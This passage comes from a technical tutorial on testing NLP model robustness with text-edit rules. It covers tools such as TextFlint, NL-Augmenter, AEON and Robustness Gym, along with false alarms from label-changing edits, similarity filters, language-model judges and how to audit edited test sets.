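| Typing error, then place | Stuck in Dnever again | Stuck in Dnever again |

If the spelling rule runs first, the place rule no longer matches "Denver" and makes no edit. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, since neither rule makes a random choice. The tester should normally run rules that need a tagger or a word list before rules that damage spelling, and record the order.

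If two rules that make random choices share one random number generator, every draw by the first changes what the second draws. Giving each rule its own seed for each item avoids this.

The toolkit *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lets the tester specify such combinations in a settings file. In its example for sentiment analysis, one entry is a rule that imitates scanning errors, and the next is a pair of rules that insert adverbs and then swap names. The file sets the strength of individual rules, so it also serves as a record of what the tester did.

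### Larger collections of rules

Testers rarely need to write every rule themselves. Dhole and colleagues counted 12 rules in CheckList, fewer than 20 in Robustness Gym, 80 in TextFlint and 117 in NL-Augmenter. These counts are only a rough guide to variety, because some rules apply the same idea to different languages, such as separate keyboard-error rules for English, Chinese and a group of Indian languages.

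TextFlint supports English and Chinese and covers 12 tasks. It has 20 universal rules, which can run on any task, and 60 task-specific rules. The tester names the task in the settings file. Gui and colleagues also provide 6,903 edited data sets, made from 24 well-known ones, for testers who don't want to generate their own.

Many volunteers contributed to NL-Augmenter. From 170 submissions, its organisers accepted 117 edit rules and 23 filters, which select subpopulations. At least two reviewers looked at each submission, and they rejected any that could change the label without a way to track the change. Every rule lists its languages and the tasks it suits. For example, a rule that changes amounts of money lists text classification and text-to-text generation, and carries a warning that it may alter the meaning. Rules also accept a random seed.

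The task labels help a tester find candidates, but they don't give the expected answer. "Text classification" includes both sentiment analysis, where changing an amount of money usually doesn't change the answer, and sorting payments by size, where it does. Contributors assigned many of the labels by hand, and Dhole and colleagues warn that these labels may be inconsistent. Cho and colleagues' catalogue does give expected answers, but they wrote code for only 36 of its 191 relations.

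Rules also need maintenance, because a rule can break or change its output when the tagger it relies on changes. As of May 2025, CheckList's code had last changed in January 2024, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Newer tools, including HELM and Tran's *perturber* from 2026, carry some of the same rules. Testers should check how another tool uses a rule. TextAttack packages five of CheckList's rules, including contractions and place names, but combines them with a search for edits that make the model fail, so its results are not comparable with CheckList's failure rates.

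### Rules or a language model?

Cho and colleagues wrote ordinary code for 15 of their 36 relations, mostly simple ones such as swapping letters or adding a sentence. For the rest, such as paraphrasing, they used the language model Hermes 2 to make the edits.

Rules are easier to reproduce than edits made by a language model. Hermes 2 had no option for a random seed, so running it again might have produced different edits. Cho and colleagues saw no significant differences in preliminary repeats, but they didn't repeat the full experiment. Kostić and colleagues made their edits easier to reproduce by fixing the seed and setting their Llama model to avoid random word choices. They also had it list every word it replaced, which lets a tester trace a strange result to a particular substitution. Rules that use a tagger or RoBERTa also depend partly on models, so they need the same record of versions.

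Models can edit more texts, because a rule does nothing when its condition isn't met. Dhole and colleagues measured the share of texts that each NL-Augmenter rule changed. These are the averages:

| Texts | Rules written as code | Rules that use a model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 65% | 95% |
| Questions | 61% | 93% |
| Premises for natural language inference | 64% | 93% |
| Whole film reviews | 79% | 81% |

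The gap nearly disappears for whole reviews, probably because a long text almost always contains something a rule can edit. The two groups also contain different kinds of edit, so the table doesn't show what would happen if code and a model attempted the same change. A low share isn't necessarily a fault, as long as the tester reports how many texts the rule changed, because a rule that edits only country names should leave most texts alone.

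Cho and colleagues preferred a model for complex edits mainly because its output is consistently grammatical, whereas they would have had to check the output of traditional methods. Gui and colleagues, however, attribute unnatural test sentences to unpredictable words from language models as well as to mismatched words in templates and unreliable word choices by rules. Good grammar can also hide a mistake, such as "Ladder of necessities" for "Hierarchy of needs".

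Rules can also be combined with a model. For changes to sentence structure, Kostić and colleagues used rules to decide which change a sentence allowed and then had the model write it. An active sentence could be made passive only if it had a subject other than "it", a direct object, and a main verb other than "have". Without the condition on "have", "Kim has a car" could become "A car is had by Kim". A rule usually repeats an error like this wherever the pattern occurs, so the tester can add a condition and run the rule again. A model's errors may not follow a pattern, so correcting one may not help the tester find the others.

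## Checking that an edit keeps the correct answer

If an edit changes the correct answer, a model that gives the new correct answer fails the invariance test (INV). The test's failure rate therefore means little until the tester knows how often the rule changes the correct answer.

If the model answered the original item correctly, an INV can end in four ways:

| | Model's answer changes | Model's answer stays the same |
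|---|---|---|
| Edit keeps the label | Real failure | Real pass |
| Edit changes the label | False alarm | False pass |

A synonym rule can turn "The film was funny" into "The film was odd", which changes the correct label from positive to negative. Because the test requires the prediction to stay the same, it fails a model that correctly switches to negative (a false alarm) and passes one that wrongly stays with positive (a false pass). A directional expectation test (DIR) can also raise false alarms, for example when a rule replaces "Burma" with "Myanmar" and the test requires a new answer even though both names refer to the same country.

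Testers tend to find false alarms because they read the failures. They rarely read the passes, so false passes usually go unnoticed. Together, the two errors can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a rule edits 1,000 items and changes the label of 30 of them, and two models answered all the originals correctly:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed, label changed (false alarms) | 30 | 0 |
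| Answer changed, label unchanged (real failures) | 10 | 20 |
| Answer kept, label changed (false passes) | 0 | 30 |
| Failure rate in the test | 4% | 2% |
| Share of edited items answered wrongly | 1% | 5% |

Model B looks twice as robust but gets five times as many edited items wrong. A rule that changes 3% of the correct labels introduces a large error compared with the 1% or 2% of items on which these models really failed. Better models fail on fewer items, so testing them requires edits that change fewer labels.

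Researchers still sometimes assume, without checking, that an edit preserves the label. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) carries the original labels over to texts with altered spelling and punctuation, and notes that nobody verified for each text that the label still applied. This assumption is fairly safe for rules that never change a content word, but often unsafe for rules that replace or remove words.

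### One edit, two tasks

Whether an edit keeps the label depends on the task. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rule that changes "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" to "I watched the movie at cinema, it was nice". Both sentences are positive, so the edit keeps the sentiment label. But if the sentence is the premise in a natural language inference item with the hypothesis "I went out for the movie", the edit changes the label from contradiction to entailment.

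An edit can change the correct label even when the original and edited texts mean almost the same thing. *NLP Verification* (2024) includes a data set for spotting users who ask a chatbot whether it is a machine. In one item, the user asks "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", and the edited version is "does that make it a machine or a person". The edit changes "you" to "it", so the user is no longer asking about the chatbot. Both annotators rated the texts as very similar, but neither accepted the old label for the edited version.

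Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, compared how often edits keep their label in two tasks. They ran the same twelve attack methods on three sentiment data sets and three data sets of abusive comments, then asked crowd workers to rate the sentiment or toxicity of 5,581 successful edits. Between 48% and 52% of the sentiment edits kept their label, compared with about 81% of the abuse edits. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The sentiment of a short review often depends on a single word like this, whereas an abusive comment probably remains abusive after most single-word changes. The comparison is rough because the texts differ as well as the tasks, and the researchers attacked only comments that were toxic to begin with.

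### How many reported failures are false alarms

Huang and colleagues checked the reported failures from four testing techniques. One was CheckList's set of rules for contractions, expansions and swapped names. The other three were adversarial searches. GA tries combinations of similar words, BAE uses BERT to generate replacements for the words that most affect the model's output, and PSO takes replacements from a database of word meanings.

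Each technique edited 400 texts from each of five data sets, which covered sentiment, natural language inference and duplicate questions, for a total of 8,000 test cases. The researchers ran BERT models on these cases and recorded 3,262 errors. They picked 100 of the reported errors from each data set and had three crowd workers do the task on each edited text. In 44% of these 500 cases, the reported error was a false alarm, because the workers' answer differed from the label that the technique had carried over from the original text.

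If the same 44% share of false alarms holds for all 3,262 reported errors, about 1,435 were false alarms and about 1,827 were real. The paper gives 1,435 as the number of real errors, which appears to be a slip. The models therefore failed on about 23% of the 8,000 cases, not the 41% that the techniques reported. This is an estimate, because the researchers took equal samples from each data set regardless of how many errors it had.

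The 44% figure doesn't apply to simple rules. An adversarial search looks for edits that change the model's answer. Reversing the meaning is one of the most reliable ways to do that, so the search collects false alarms. The paper gives no separate rates for the four techniques, so the share of false alarms among the CheckList cases is unknown.

The researchers sampled only reported errors, so the study gives no estimate of false passes among the other 4,738 cases. They also describe no unedited control items. Crowd workers sometimes disagree with a data set's labels even on unedited text, so some of the 44% may be such disagreement.

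### Rates for simple rules

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, studied the kind of fixed rules that most testers would write. They showed 20 people samples of edited texts next to the originals. In the first part of the study, the edits were typing errors, changes of letter case, repeated words, and wrong or changed verb forms. The participants judged 94% of these edited texts to be understandable and unchanged in meaning.

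The second part covered rules that delete a word, replace words with synonyms, add or remove a negation, or shuffle neighbouring words. This time the participants judged whether the edited text still fitted its label:

| Judgement | Share of edited texts |
|---|---|
| Meaningful, and the label still fits | 39% |
| Meaningful, but needs a different label | 12% |
| No longer meaningful | 49% |

The largest group doesn't appear in the two-by-two table because these texts have no correct answer. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) describes nine kinds of edit designed to make texts invalid. Crowd workers asked to label the edited texts got 35% right on natural language inference and 49% on sentiment, about what they would get by guessing. A model that gives its original answer to a text like this passes an INV, although nothing in the text supports the answer.

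Moradi and Samwald pooled several rules in each group, so their results don't give a rate for synonyms alone. The negation rule, unlike the others, is supposed to change the meaning, so a tester would normally give it a new expected answer. In *NLP Verification*, people judged that about 85% to 88% of rule-based edits kept the label, which is lower than the 94%. If the remaining 12% to 15% really had a different label, they could account for most of a good model's failures.

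### Why similarity scores miss small decisive edits

Many tools try to remove bad edits automatically by measuring how similar the edited text is to the original. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the tool calculates the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The tool rejects any edit that scores below a threshold.

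Similarity scores work poorly for this check because an edit rule usually changes one or two words, so the unchanged text mostly determines the score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a long sentence saying that extra funding "may be available". Adding "very well" after "may" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, but negating the sentence gave a higher score, 0.98.

Opposites also tend to have similar embeddings, because they appear in similar sentences. Huang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.846 between BERT's embeddings of "reject" and "accept".

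Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working filter of this type, meant to catch rewritten instructions that no longer matched the original. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608, above the filter's threshold of 0.60. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because the scores of these rewrites (0.832 to 0.9997) overlapped with those of the faithful ones (0.869 to 0.993).

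Frias found that when the reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models told them apart fairly well. They scored 0.79 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reversals normally share far more words with the original than paraphrases do. The test sets were also small, and one person labelled them.

AEON, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, gives extra weight to the part of the text that changed. It works as follows:

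1. It compares the two texts and finds every position where they differ.
2. Around each position it takes a patch, consisting of the changed word and two words on either side.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two versions of each patch.
4. It combines the lowest patch score, the average patch score and the score for the whole text:

similarity = 0.1 × lowest patch + 0.2 × average patch + 0.7 × whole text

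Neighbouring words determine which meaning a word has. One search changed a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged" to "100% indicted". The two words are synonyms in a legal context, but here "charged" refers to the phone's battery. In another case, a search changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a film review. AEON gave the pair a score of 0.58, well below its threshold of 0.87 for sentiment.

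The threshold is 0.87 for sentiment, 0.90 for natural language inference and 0.91 for duplicate questions. Changes of meaning are less likely to alter a sentiment label than a judgement on whether two questions ask the same thing. AEON also scores how naturally each edited text reads, by hiding one word at a time and measuring the probability a language model assigns to the hidden word.

Keeping only the cases that passed both thresholds cut the share of reported failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26%. Huang and colleagues appear to have set the thresholds on the same cases they used to measure the improvement, which would make it look larger than it would be on new data. They also don't report how many real failures the filter removed. The score matched people's ratings of meaning well for sentiment but only weakly for duplicate questions (0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), the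 task with the strictest threshold.

A natural language inference model can also serve as the filter. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) note that swapping the animals in "The snake bites the tiger" keeps every word but changes who gets bitten. An inference model can label such a pair a contradiction. For edits that should preserve meaning, the tester would discard pairs that the model labels contradictory or neutral. For edits that should change meaning, the tester would discard pairs in which each sentence entails the other. Li and colleagues filtered for changed meaning, keeping only pairs that the model was more than 90% sure were contradictory. Two people checked 200 of these pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in 98% to 100% of them.

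This strict filter suits a tester who can discard many edits, but the approach may not work on new texts. When Frias replaced the cosine score with an inference model, the model scored 0.83 on the first set of texts but only 0.53, close to chance, on texts written separately.

### What stricter standards do to the results

People can judge meaning better than a similarity score can, but their answers depend on how the question is worded. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that earlier studies often asked raters how "similar" two texts were. Raters may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. The researchers instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, and required an average score of at least 4 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly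 agree).

Edits from two well-known synonym attacks fell short of this standard, averaging 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. One TextFooler edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched the human ratings. They required a similarity of 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the whole sentences, and they added a grammar checker. Ratings rose to about 4, and the attacks mostly stopped working:

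| Data set | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop in attack success came from the word threshold. When it was removed, attacks again succeeded on 53% to 87% of items, while removing the sentence threshold raised success only to between 23% and 45%. Like AEON's patches, the word threshold applies directly to the edited text.

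Not all the lost successes were false alarms, because strict thresholds also reject some acceptable edits that would have exposed real failures. The result shows that an attack's success rate depends heavily on which edits it may use, and Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) estimates from human ratings of single substitutions that 96% to 99% of successful attacks did not preserve the meaning. The estimate wrongly assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent of one another.

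### Using a language model as the judge

Human ratings are slow, so many testers now ask a language model whether the original and edited texts mean the same thing. Tran used this method to check *perturber*, IBM's library of 68 edits in 11 families. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged each of 313 pairs three times.

A high rate of "same meaning" could mean that the edits barely changed the texts. Tran therefore also measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. The typical distance ranged from 0.13 for the family of edits that alters characters to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the edits changed the texts noticeably.

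These are some of the results:

| Edits | Example | Share judged to have the same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Doubling some of the spaces | 1.00 |
| Normalisation | Replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones | 1.00 |
| Padding | Adding blank lines before and after the text | 1.00 |
| Word level | Typing errors, synonyms, dropped minor words | 0.74 |
| Negative control | Edits that deliberately change the content, such as adding hidden instructions | 0.15 |

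The negative control is useful because if the judge had approved these edits too, its approval of the others would have been meaningless. The check also uncovered two faults in the library, which Tran corrected.

The rates are weak evidence, however, because all 313 pairs came from six input texts, and Tran describes them as a demonstration that the method works. The six texts also distort some rates. The judge gave low scores to edits of JSON schemas (formal descriptions of data), but only one or two of the texts contained one.

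Edit distance can't correct a judge that is too lenient, because it shows that the text changed, not whether the meaning stayed the same. One of Tran's own examples changes "What is the capital of France" into a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge labelled the two the same. The paper prints only the start of the new question, but such a question is unlikely to have the answer "Paris".

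The control doesn't settle this either, since a judge that notices an added instruction can still miss a small edit that changes the correct answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven model judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. People first decided which edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, such as a change of format, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Deleting a hedge, such as changing "may improve" to "improves", changed the verdict 21% of the time. The study didn't test whether judges can tell if two texts mean the same, but checking rule-based edits can also depend on noticing one important word.

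If a rule sometimes reverses the meaning and a lenient judge misses most of the reversals, the rule will seem almost perfect. *SPARTA* (2025) reports a similar problem with longer rewrites, some of which read like riddles but still passed as valid paraphrases. A model judge is useful for finding obviously broken edits in a large test set, but to rely on its rates, the tester needs to check its judgments against people's and include some small reversals among the controls.

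### Auditing a rule

Having people check a sample of a rule's edits is the surest way to find out how often the rule changes the label. Rules fail at very different rates, so each one needs its own sample. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) describes a check of 381 edited items, chosen to give a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin applies to the whole collection, which covers 34 editing methods. Each method gets about eleven items, too few to judge it individually. Even if a tester checks 50 edits from one rule and finds no changed labels, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

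The tester should sample failures and passes separately, because false alarms are among the failures and false passes among the passes. Suppose the energy supplier runs its street-name rule on 2,000 complaints, and the urgency changes in 120 of them, a failure rate of 6%. The list of street names includes some with hospitals on them, so the tester runs an audit:

| | Failures | Passes |
|---|---|---|
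| Items | 120 | 1,880 |
| Items checked | 60 | 100 |
| Label changed | 15 (25%) | 2 (2%) |
| Estimate for all items | 30 false alarms | 38 false passes |

Removing these 68 or so faulty items leaves 90 real failures among about 1,930 sound items, or 4.7%. The estimate of false passes is much less certain, because finding 2 in 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7%, or roughly 10 to 130 complaints. Passes usually outnumber failures, so they need the larger sample.

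Each rater should first see the edited text alone and do the task, such as rating a complaint's urgency as high, medium or low. Raters need the same written label definitions that the tester used, and an option for texts that have no clear answer. They should then see the original and judge whether the edit preserved its meaning. The task answers determine whether the item is valid, while the meaning ratings help to explain why an item failed and can expose careless answers. In their own study, Huang and colleagues found 66 items that workers had given a new label while rating the meaning as nearly unchanged, and had two experienced annotators judge them again. That combination isn't always a mistake, as the chatbot question shows.

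The sample should include unedited items, and the raters shouldn't know which these are. If the raters disagree with the original label on 8% of unedited items and 11% of edited ones, the edit probably accounts for only about three points of the 11%. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* used 50 unedited items alongside 50 for each kind of edit. A few deliberately bad edits show whether raters are paying attention, and *Brittlebench* (2026) mixed some into its sample for a similar reason.

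Three raters per item allow a majority decision and a measure of how often they agree. Low agreement can mean that the rule is unclear. Chen and colleagues asked three people whether supposedly harmless edits made a claim stronger. The raters agreed every time about format changes but only 40% of the time about added explanations, so the researchers dropped that kind of edit from the results.

The same raters found a fault that the researchers had not foreseen. The model that wrote the edits had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. In the first batch, a majority of raters judged that 67% of the 46 padded sentences had changed in strength. Rewording the model's instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected sentences containing phrases from a fixed list reduced the share to 11%.

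For each rule, the tester should report how many items people checked, how many changed label, and how many had no clear answer, along with the same figures for the unedited controls. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, is a useful example. Three experts checked 500 edited solutions without knowing which type of edit each one had, and the paper lists the share of invalid items for each type. The share was 3.6% for solutions padded with extra steps.

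Three people checking 50 edits for each rule need a combined two and a half hours per rule, based on Moradi and Samwald's estimate of about a minute per item. A tester with less time should start with the rules that replace, remove or reorder words, since typing errors rarely change the label. If the tester repairs a rule after the audit, for example by taking the hospital streets off the list, the new version needs a fresh sample, because the old one contains only faults the tester has already seen.

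## Building and recording the edited test sets with Robustness Gym

After writing and auditing the rules, a tester has to keep track of the original items, an edited copy for each rule, and a second copy for each rule that needed repair. Robustness Gym is a toolkit for building these test sets, running a model on them, and recording where each one came from.

Goel and colleagues designed Robustness Gym to address three problems. First, testers didn't know which evaluation to run next. CheckList's matrix lists skills to test, but it doesn't help someone with two days and no graphics processor decide whether to start with typing errors or long texts. Second, most tools handled only one or two kinds of evaluation, so a tester who wanted several had to combine different programs. Third, results were scattered across these tools in different formats, and few people published them. In September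 2020 the researchers collected the model cards (descriptions of models) for all 3,301 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 922 models had a card with any text, and only 197 (6% of all models) had a card with any information about evaluation.

Robustness Gym organizes testing as a loop of three steps, called contemplate, create and consolidate. The tester decides what to evaluate, builds the test sets, then collects the sets and results in one place and uses the results to decide what to evaluate next.

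Goel and colleagues offer rules of thumb for the first step. A tester worried about spammers should run adversarial attacks. One with little computing power should start with subpopulations, because selecting existing items lets the tester reuse the model's earlier answers. Easy tests should come before hard ones, and large groups of items before small ones. The tester should also keep old test sets and rerun them whenever the model changes, as software engineers do to catch faults that return. They present this advice as a first attempt and did not compare testers who followed it with testers who didn't.

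### Selecting items and editing them

Robustness Gym uses the word "slice" for any collection of examples assembled for evaluation. Its four kinds of evaluation are four ways to make a slice. For natural language inference, they could look like this:

| Kind | Example | Where the label comes from | Does the model need to run again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation | Items with a "not" in the hypothesis | The original data set | No |
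| Transformation | Every item, with typing errors added | The original item, if the edit preserves it | Yes, once per edited item |
| Adversarial attack | Items with a word replaced because the replacement changes the answer | The original item, if the edit preserves it | Yes, often many times per item |
| Evaluation set | A separate inference data set, such as one written to catch models that rely on shared words | Its own authors | Yes |

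Goel and colleagues count CheckList as an evaluation set. But their list of slices that a tester could build has separate entries for edits that should leave the answer unchanged and edits that should change it, and they group both with adversarial tests. An INV test could therefore appear under any of three headings, so a reader comparing two evaluations should check how each test set was made instead of relying on its category.

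Selecting and editing test items have opposite weaknesses. A selected item is a real text with its original label, but items that share one property usually share others too. A model may classify reviews under 50 words less accurately because they are short, or because people write short reviews about different things. An edited item differs from its original only by the edit, so if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, any change in its answer must come from the edit. However, the edit may also have changed the correct answer or produced a text that nobody would write.

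### One data set from start to finish

Goel and colleagues ran a BERT model on SNLI, a large inference data set from Stanford. In an invented example, the premise is "A man is playing the guitar", the hypothesis is "The man is not making music", and the label is contradiction.

The tester loads the data and runs a CachedOperation, which computes extra information about each item and stores it beside the text. A typical one runs spaCy, a language-processing library, to split the text into words and mark names and parts of speech. This can be slow, and several slices may need the results, so the software computes them once. With shared tags, a filter for place names and a rule that replaces them also use the same list of names.

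A SliceBuilder then uses the text and the stored information to make slices. One SliceBuilder could select every hypothesis that contains "not", "no" or "never", which would include our item. Another could imitate a slip on the keyboard and change the hypothesis to "The man is not makung music". In simplified code:

```
snli     = SpacyOp()(snli, ["premise", "hypothesis"])

negation = HasPhrase(["not", "no", "never"])
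typos    = NlpAugTransformation(keyboard_errors)

bench    = TestBench("SNLI robustness", version="0.1.0")
bench.add_slices(negation(snli, ["hypothesis"]))
bench.add_slices(typos(snli, ["premise", "hypothesis"]))
bench.create_report(model)
```

The words in square brackets after `snli` specify which part of the item the software uses. A filter needs as much care as an edit rule. This one misses "nobody", for instance, and probably "isn't" as well.

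According to the Robustness Gym documentation, a SliceBuilder also returns a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each item and a column for each slice. The tester can use it to find items that belong to two slices, such as short items that contain a negation. SliceBuilders can also run in sequence, for example to select the items where premise and hypothesis differ most in length and then add typing errors only to those. The order matters because a typing error can turn "not" into "nit", and a negation filter that runs afterwards will miss the item.

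A TestBench holds the finished slices under a name and a version number, which the tester raises after adding or changing slices. For each slice, it records the original data source and the sequence of SliceBuilders that produced it. A colleague who receives the TestBench can test another model on the same slices or use the record to rebuild them.

Finally, the software prints a Robustness Report with one line per slice. These are some of the results that Goel and colleagues published for BERT:

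| Slice | Kind | Items (rounded) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | Evaluation set | 9,840 | 90.9% |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Subpopulation | 109 | 90.8% |
| Negation in the premise | Subpopulation | 39 | 79.5% |
| Typing errors | Transformation | 9,140 | 65.8% |
| Synonyms | Transformation | 9,840 | 75.4% |
| BAE (replacement words from BERT) | Attack | 2,920 | 80.3% |

The report also lists how often each label is correct in a slice and how often the model predicts it. On items with typing errors, BERT predicted "contradiction" 44% of the time, although it was the correct answer for only about 33%. A misspelled word in the hypothesis no longer matches the same word in the premise, and the model may treat the mismatch as a contradiction.

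The slice with typing errors is about 700 items smaller than the full set, perhaps because the rule left some items unchanged. This makes the comparison less exact but hardly affects the conclusion. Even if BERT had answered all 700 missing items correctly, its accuracy on the unedited versions of the other 9,140 would have been about 90.2%, so the typing errors lowered its accuracy by at least 24 points.

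The scores don't show whether the attack's edits are more harmful than random typing errors, because the two slices hold different items. In the attack slice, 58% of the items are neutral, compared with a third of the full data set. This may be why the attack looks milder, even though it searches for damaging edits.

Results on the small subpopulations need more caution. BERT got 8 of the 39 items with a negated premise wrong, compared with the three or four expected from its average error rate. The report lists nine subpopulations, so one accuracy this low may be due to chance.

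Testing a model only on existing items that contain negation can miss its problems with negation. BERT did as well on the 109 items with a negated hypothesis as on the rest, but 61% of those items are contradictions, so a model that simply associated "not" with contradiction would get most of them right. Naik and colleagues' "and false is not true" rule breaks that association, and it cut another inference model's accuracy by almost half.

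The printed report leaves out details a reader needs, including whether the typing errors went into the premise, the hypothesis or both, and how many each item contains. It gives accuracy for each slice but not the number of items on which the model changed its answer, so it can't replace the pairwise comparison that an INV makes. Edited items also inherit their labels from the originals, so false alarms count as errors in the accuracy on the synonym slice. The tester has to add the result of the audit separately.

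### Three hours with a commercial sentiment model

Goel and colleagues tried the loop on the sentiment service in Salesforce's Einstein product. One member of the team that built the service joined them by video for three hours. The team supplied its evaluation data. The researchers could send texts to the model but not look inside it, and they ran everything else on a laptop.

| What they tested | Result |
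|---|---|
| Subpopulations with identity words (nine words) | No drop compared with the average |
| Subpopulations with words for particular topics | Drops of up to 18% |
| Four transformations imitating typing errors and paraphrases | Drop of 6% |
| One public sentiment data set | Drop of 5% |

They tested 172 subpopulations, and accuracy, or whichever measure they used, fell noticeably on 12 of them. The paper's abstract gives drops of "18%+", but the description of the session gives 18% as the upper limit. The largest drop was on examples about one topic, not on edited examples. It's unclear whether these figures are percentage points or percentages of the original score.

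Without slice sizes or a significance test, it is hard to know how many of the 12 weak subpopulations reflect real weaknesses in the model. If the model were equally good on every topic, a test that wrongly flags 5% of slices would still flag eight or nine out of 172. An 18% drop would be convincing on a topic with several hundred items but not on one with 20.

The team was mainly concerned about the identity words, and the model was about as accurate on texts that contain them as on other texts. This doesn't show that the model would give the same answer if someone replaced one identity word with another, which is what an edit rule for fairness would test. For example, the model might wrongly lower its rating of texts that mention one group but still be accurate on them because most of the texts about that group in the data happen to be complaints.

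The session covered far more slices than Microsoft's five-hour CheckList session, which produced about 20 working tests. The difference comes mostly from filters. Once the model has labelled the team's data, adding a filter takes one line of code and no further model runs. CheckList's tests take longer because somebody has to think of each one and state the expected answer.

The participant rated the toolkit five out of five for ease of use, but one of the researchers had shared a screen and run all the tests, so this is weak evidence that newcomers would find it easy. For usefulness, the participant gave adversarial attacks five, although the account of the session doesn't list any, transformations four and evaluation sets three. Nobody tested whether the findings led to a better model. The researchers couldn't retrain the model and could only recommend adding similar examples to the training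 data.

### What selecting can show that editing cannot

Entity linking matches a name in a text to the right entry in a database such as Wikipedia. In "She drove a Lincoln to Lincoln", the first name should link to the car company and the second to the city in Nebraska. In *Goodwill Hunting*, Goel, Orr and colleagues (2021) used Robustness Gym to compare commercial services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon with research systems, including Bootleg.

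They tested the systems on 100,000 names from Wikipedia and grouped the names by how often the entity appears there. The scores are recall, the percentage of names that a system linked correctly:

| Names | Google | Microsoft | Bootleg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.2 | 66.8 | 78.7 |
| Among the 800 most popular | 82.7 | 71.7 | 83.9 |
| Rare entities | 21.6 | 55.1 | 65.2 |

Google's service beat Microsoft's by 11 points on the most popular names and trailed it by more than 33 on rare ones. This would be hard to find with an edit rule, because swapping a famous name for an obscure one leaves the rest of the sentence describing the famous one, as in "Austin, the Mile High City". Entity linking depends on that context. Selecting real sentences that contain rare names avoids the problem.

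Selection can also use the correct answer. In a study of news summaries, Goel and colleagues measured how much each human-written summary rephrased its article by the share of its word sequences that do not occur in the article. On the most heavily rephrased items, T5, a model that writes its own sentences, and a baseline that copies the article's first three sentences each scored about 9 points below their own average. No simple edit to an article would make its summary heavily rephrased.

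The results for capital letters are harder to interpret. On AIDA, another entity-linking benchmark, Goel and colleagues compared sentences in which all the names were capitalised (about 1,400) with sentences in which none were (909). The scores combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | All names capitalised | No names capitalised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 54.1 | 38.2 | −15.9 |
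| Microsoft | 66.0 | 35.7 | −30.3 |
| Amazon | 54.6 | 49.6 | −5.0 |
| Bootleg | 68.2 | 62.0 | −6.2 |
| WAT (research system) | 63.2 | 67.7 | +4.5 |
| Always choose the most popular match | 56.1 | 56.3 | +0.2 |

The earlier Robustness Gym paper calls Amazon sensitive to capitalization in one sentence and stable in another, but the scores clearly show that Google and Microsoft are the sensitive ones. Amazon's service only finds names, and the researchers used a simple rule to match them to Wikipedia entries, so Amazon's scores partly reflect that rule.

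The two groups contain different sentences, so the gaps aren't caused purely by capitals. The second group might contain more sentences about sport, for example, and every system did badly on some sports. But if the second group were simply harder, all the systems should have done worse on it, and WAT did better. Google's and Microsoft's services probably rely on capitals to find names, but a tester can't rule out that some other property of the sentences lowers only those two systems' scores.

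The second group is also surprisingly large. English names nearly always begin with a capital letter, yet the filter counted 909 of about 2,460 sentences as having no capitalised names. It may have checked for something else, such as names printed entirely in capitals. A reader would need to see the filter's code to interpret the result with confidence, so a record of how each slice was made is useful here.

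Selecting sentences revealed a suspicious difference in scores, and an edit rule could test whether capitals explain it. The rule would put the names in the first group into lower case, and the tester would run each system on both versions of the same sentences. If Microsoft's score fell by about 30 points again, capitals would explain the gap. The tester would have to leave out names that are also ordinary words, because "Turkey" becomes "turkey" and "Polish" becomes "polish".

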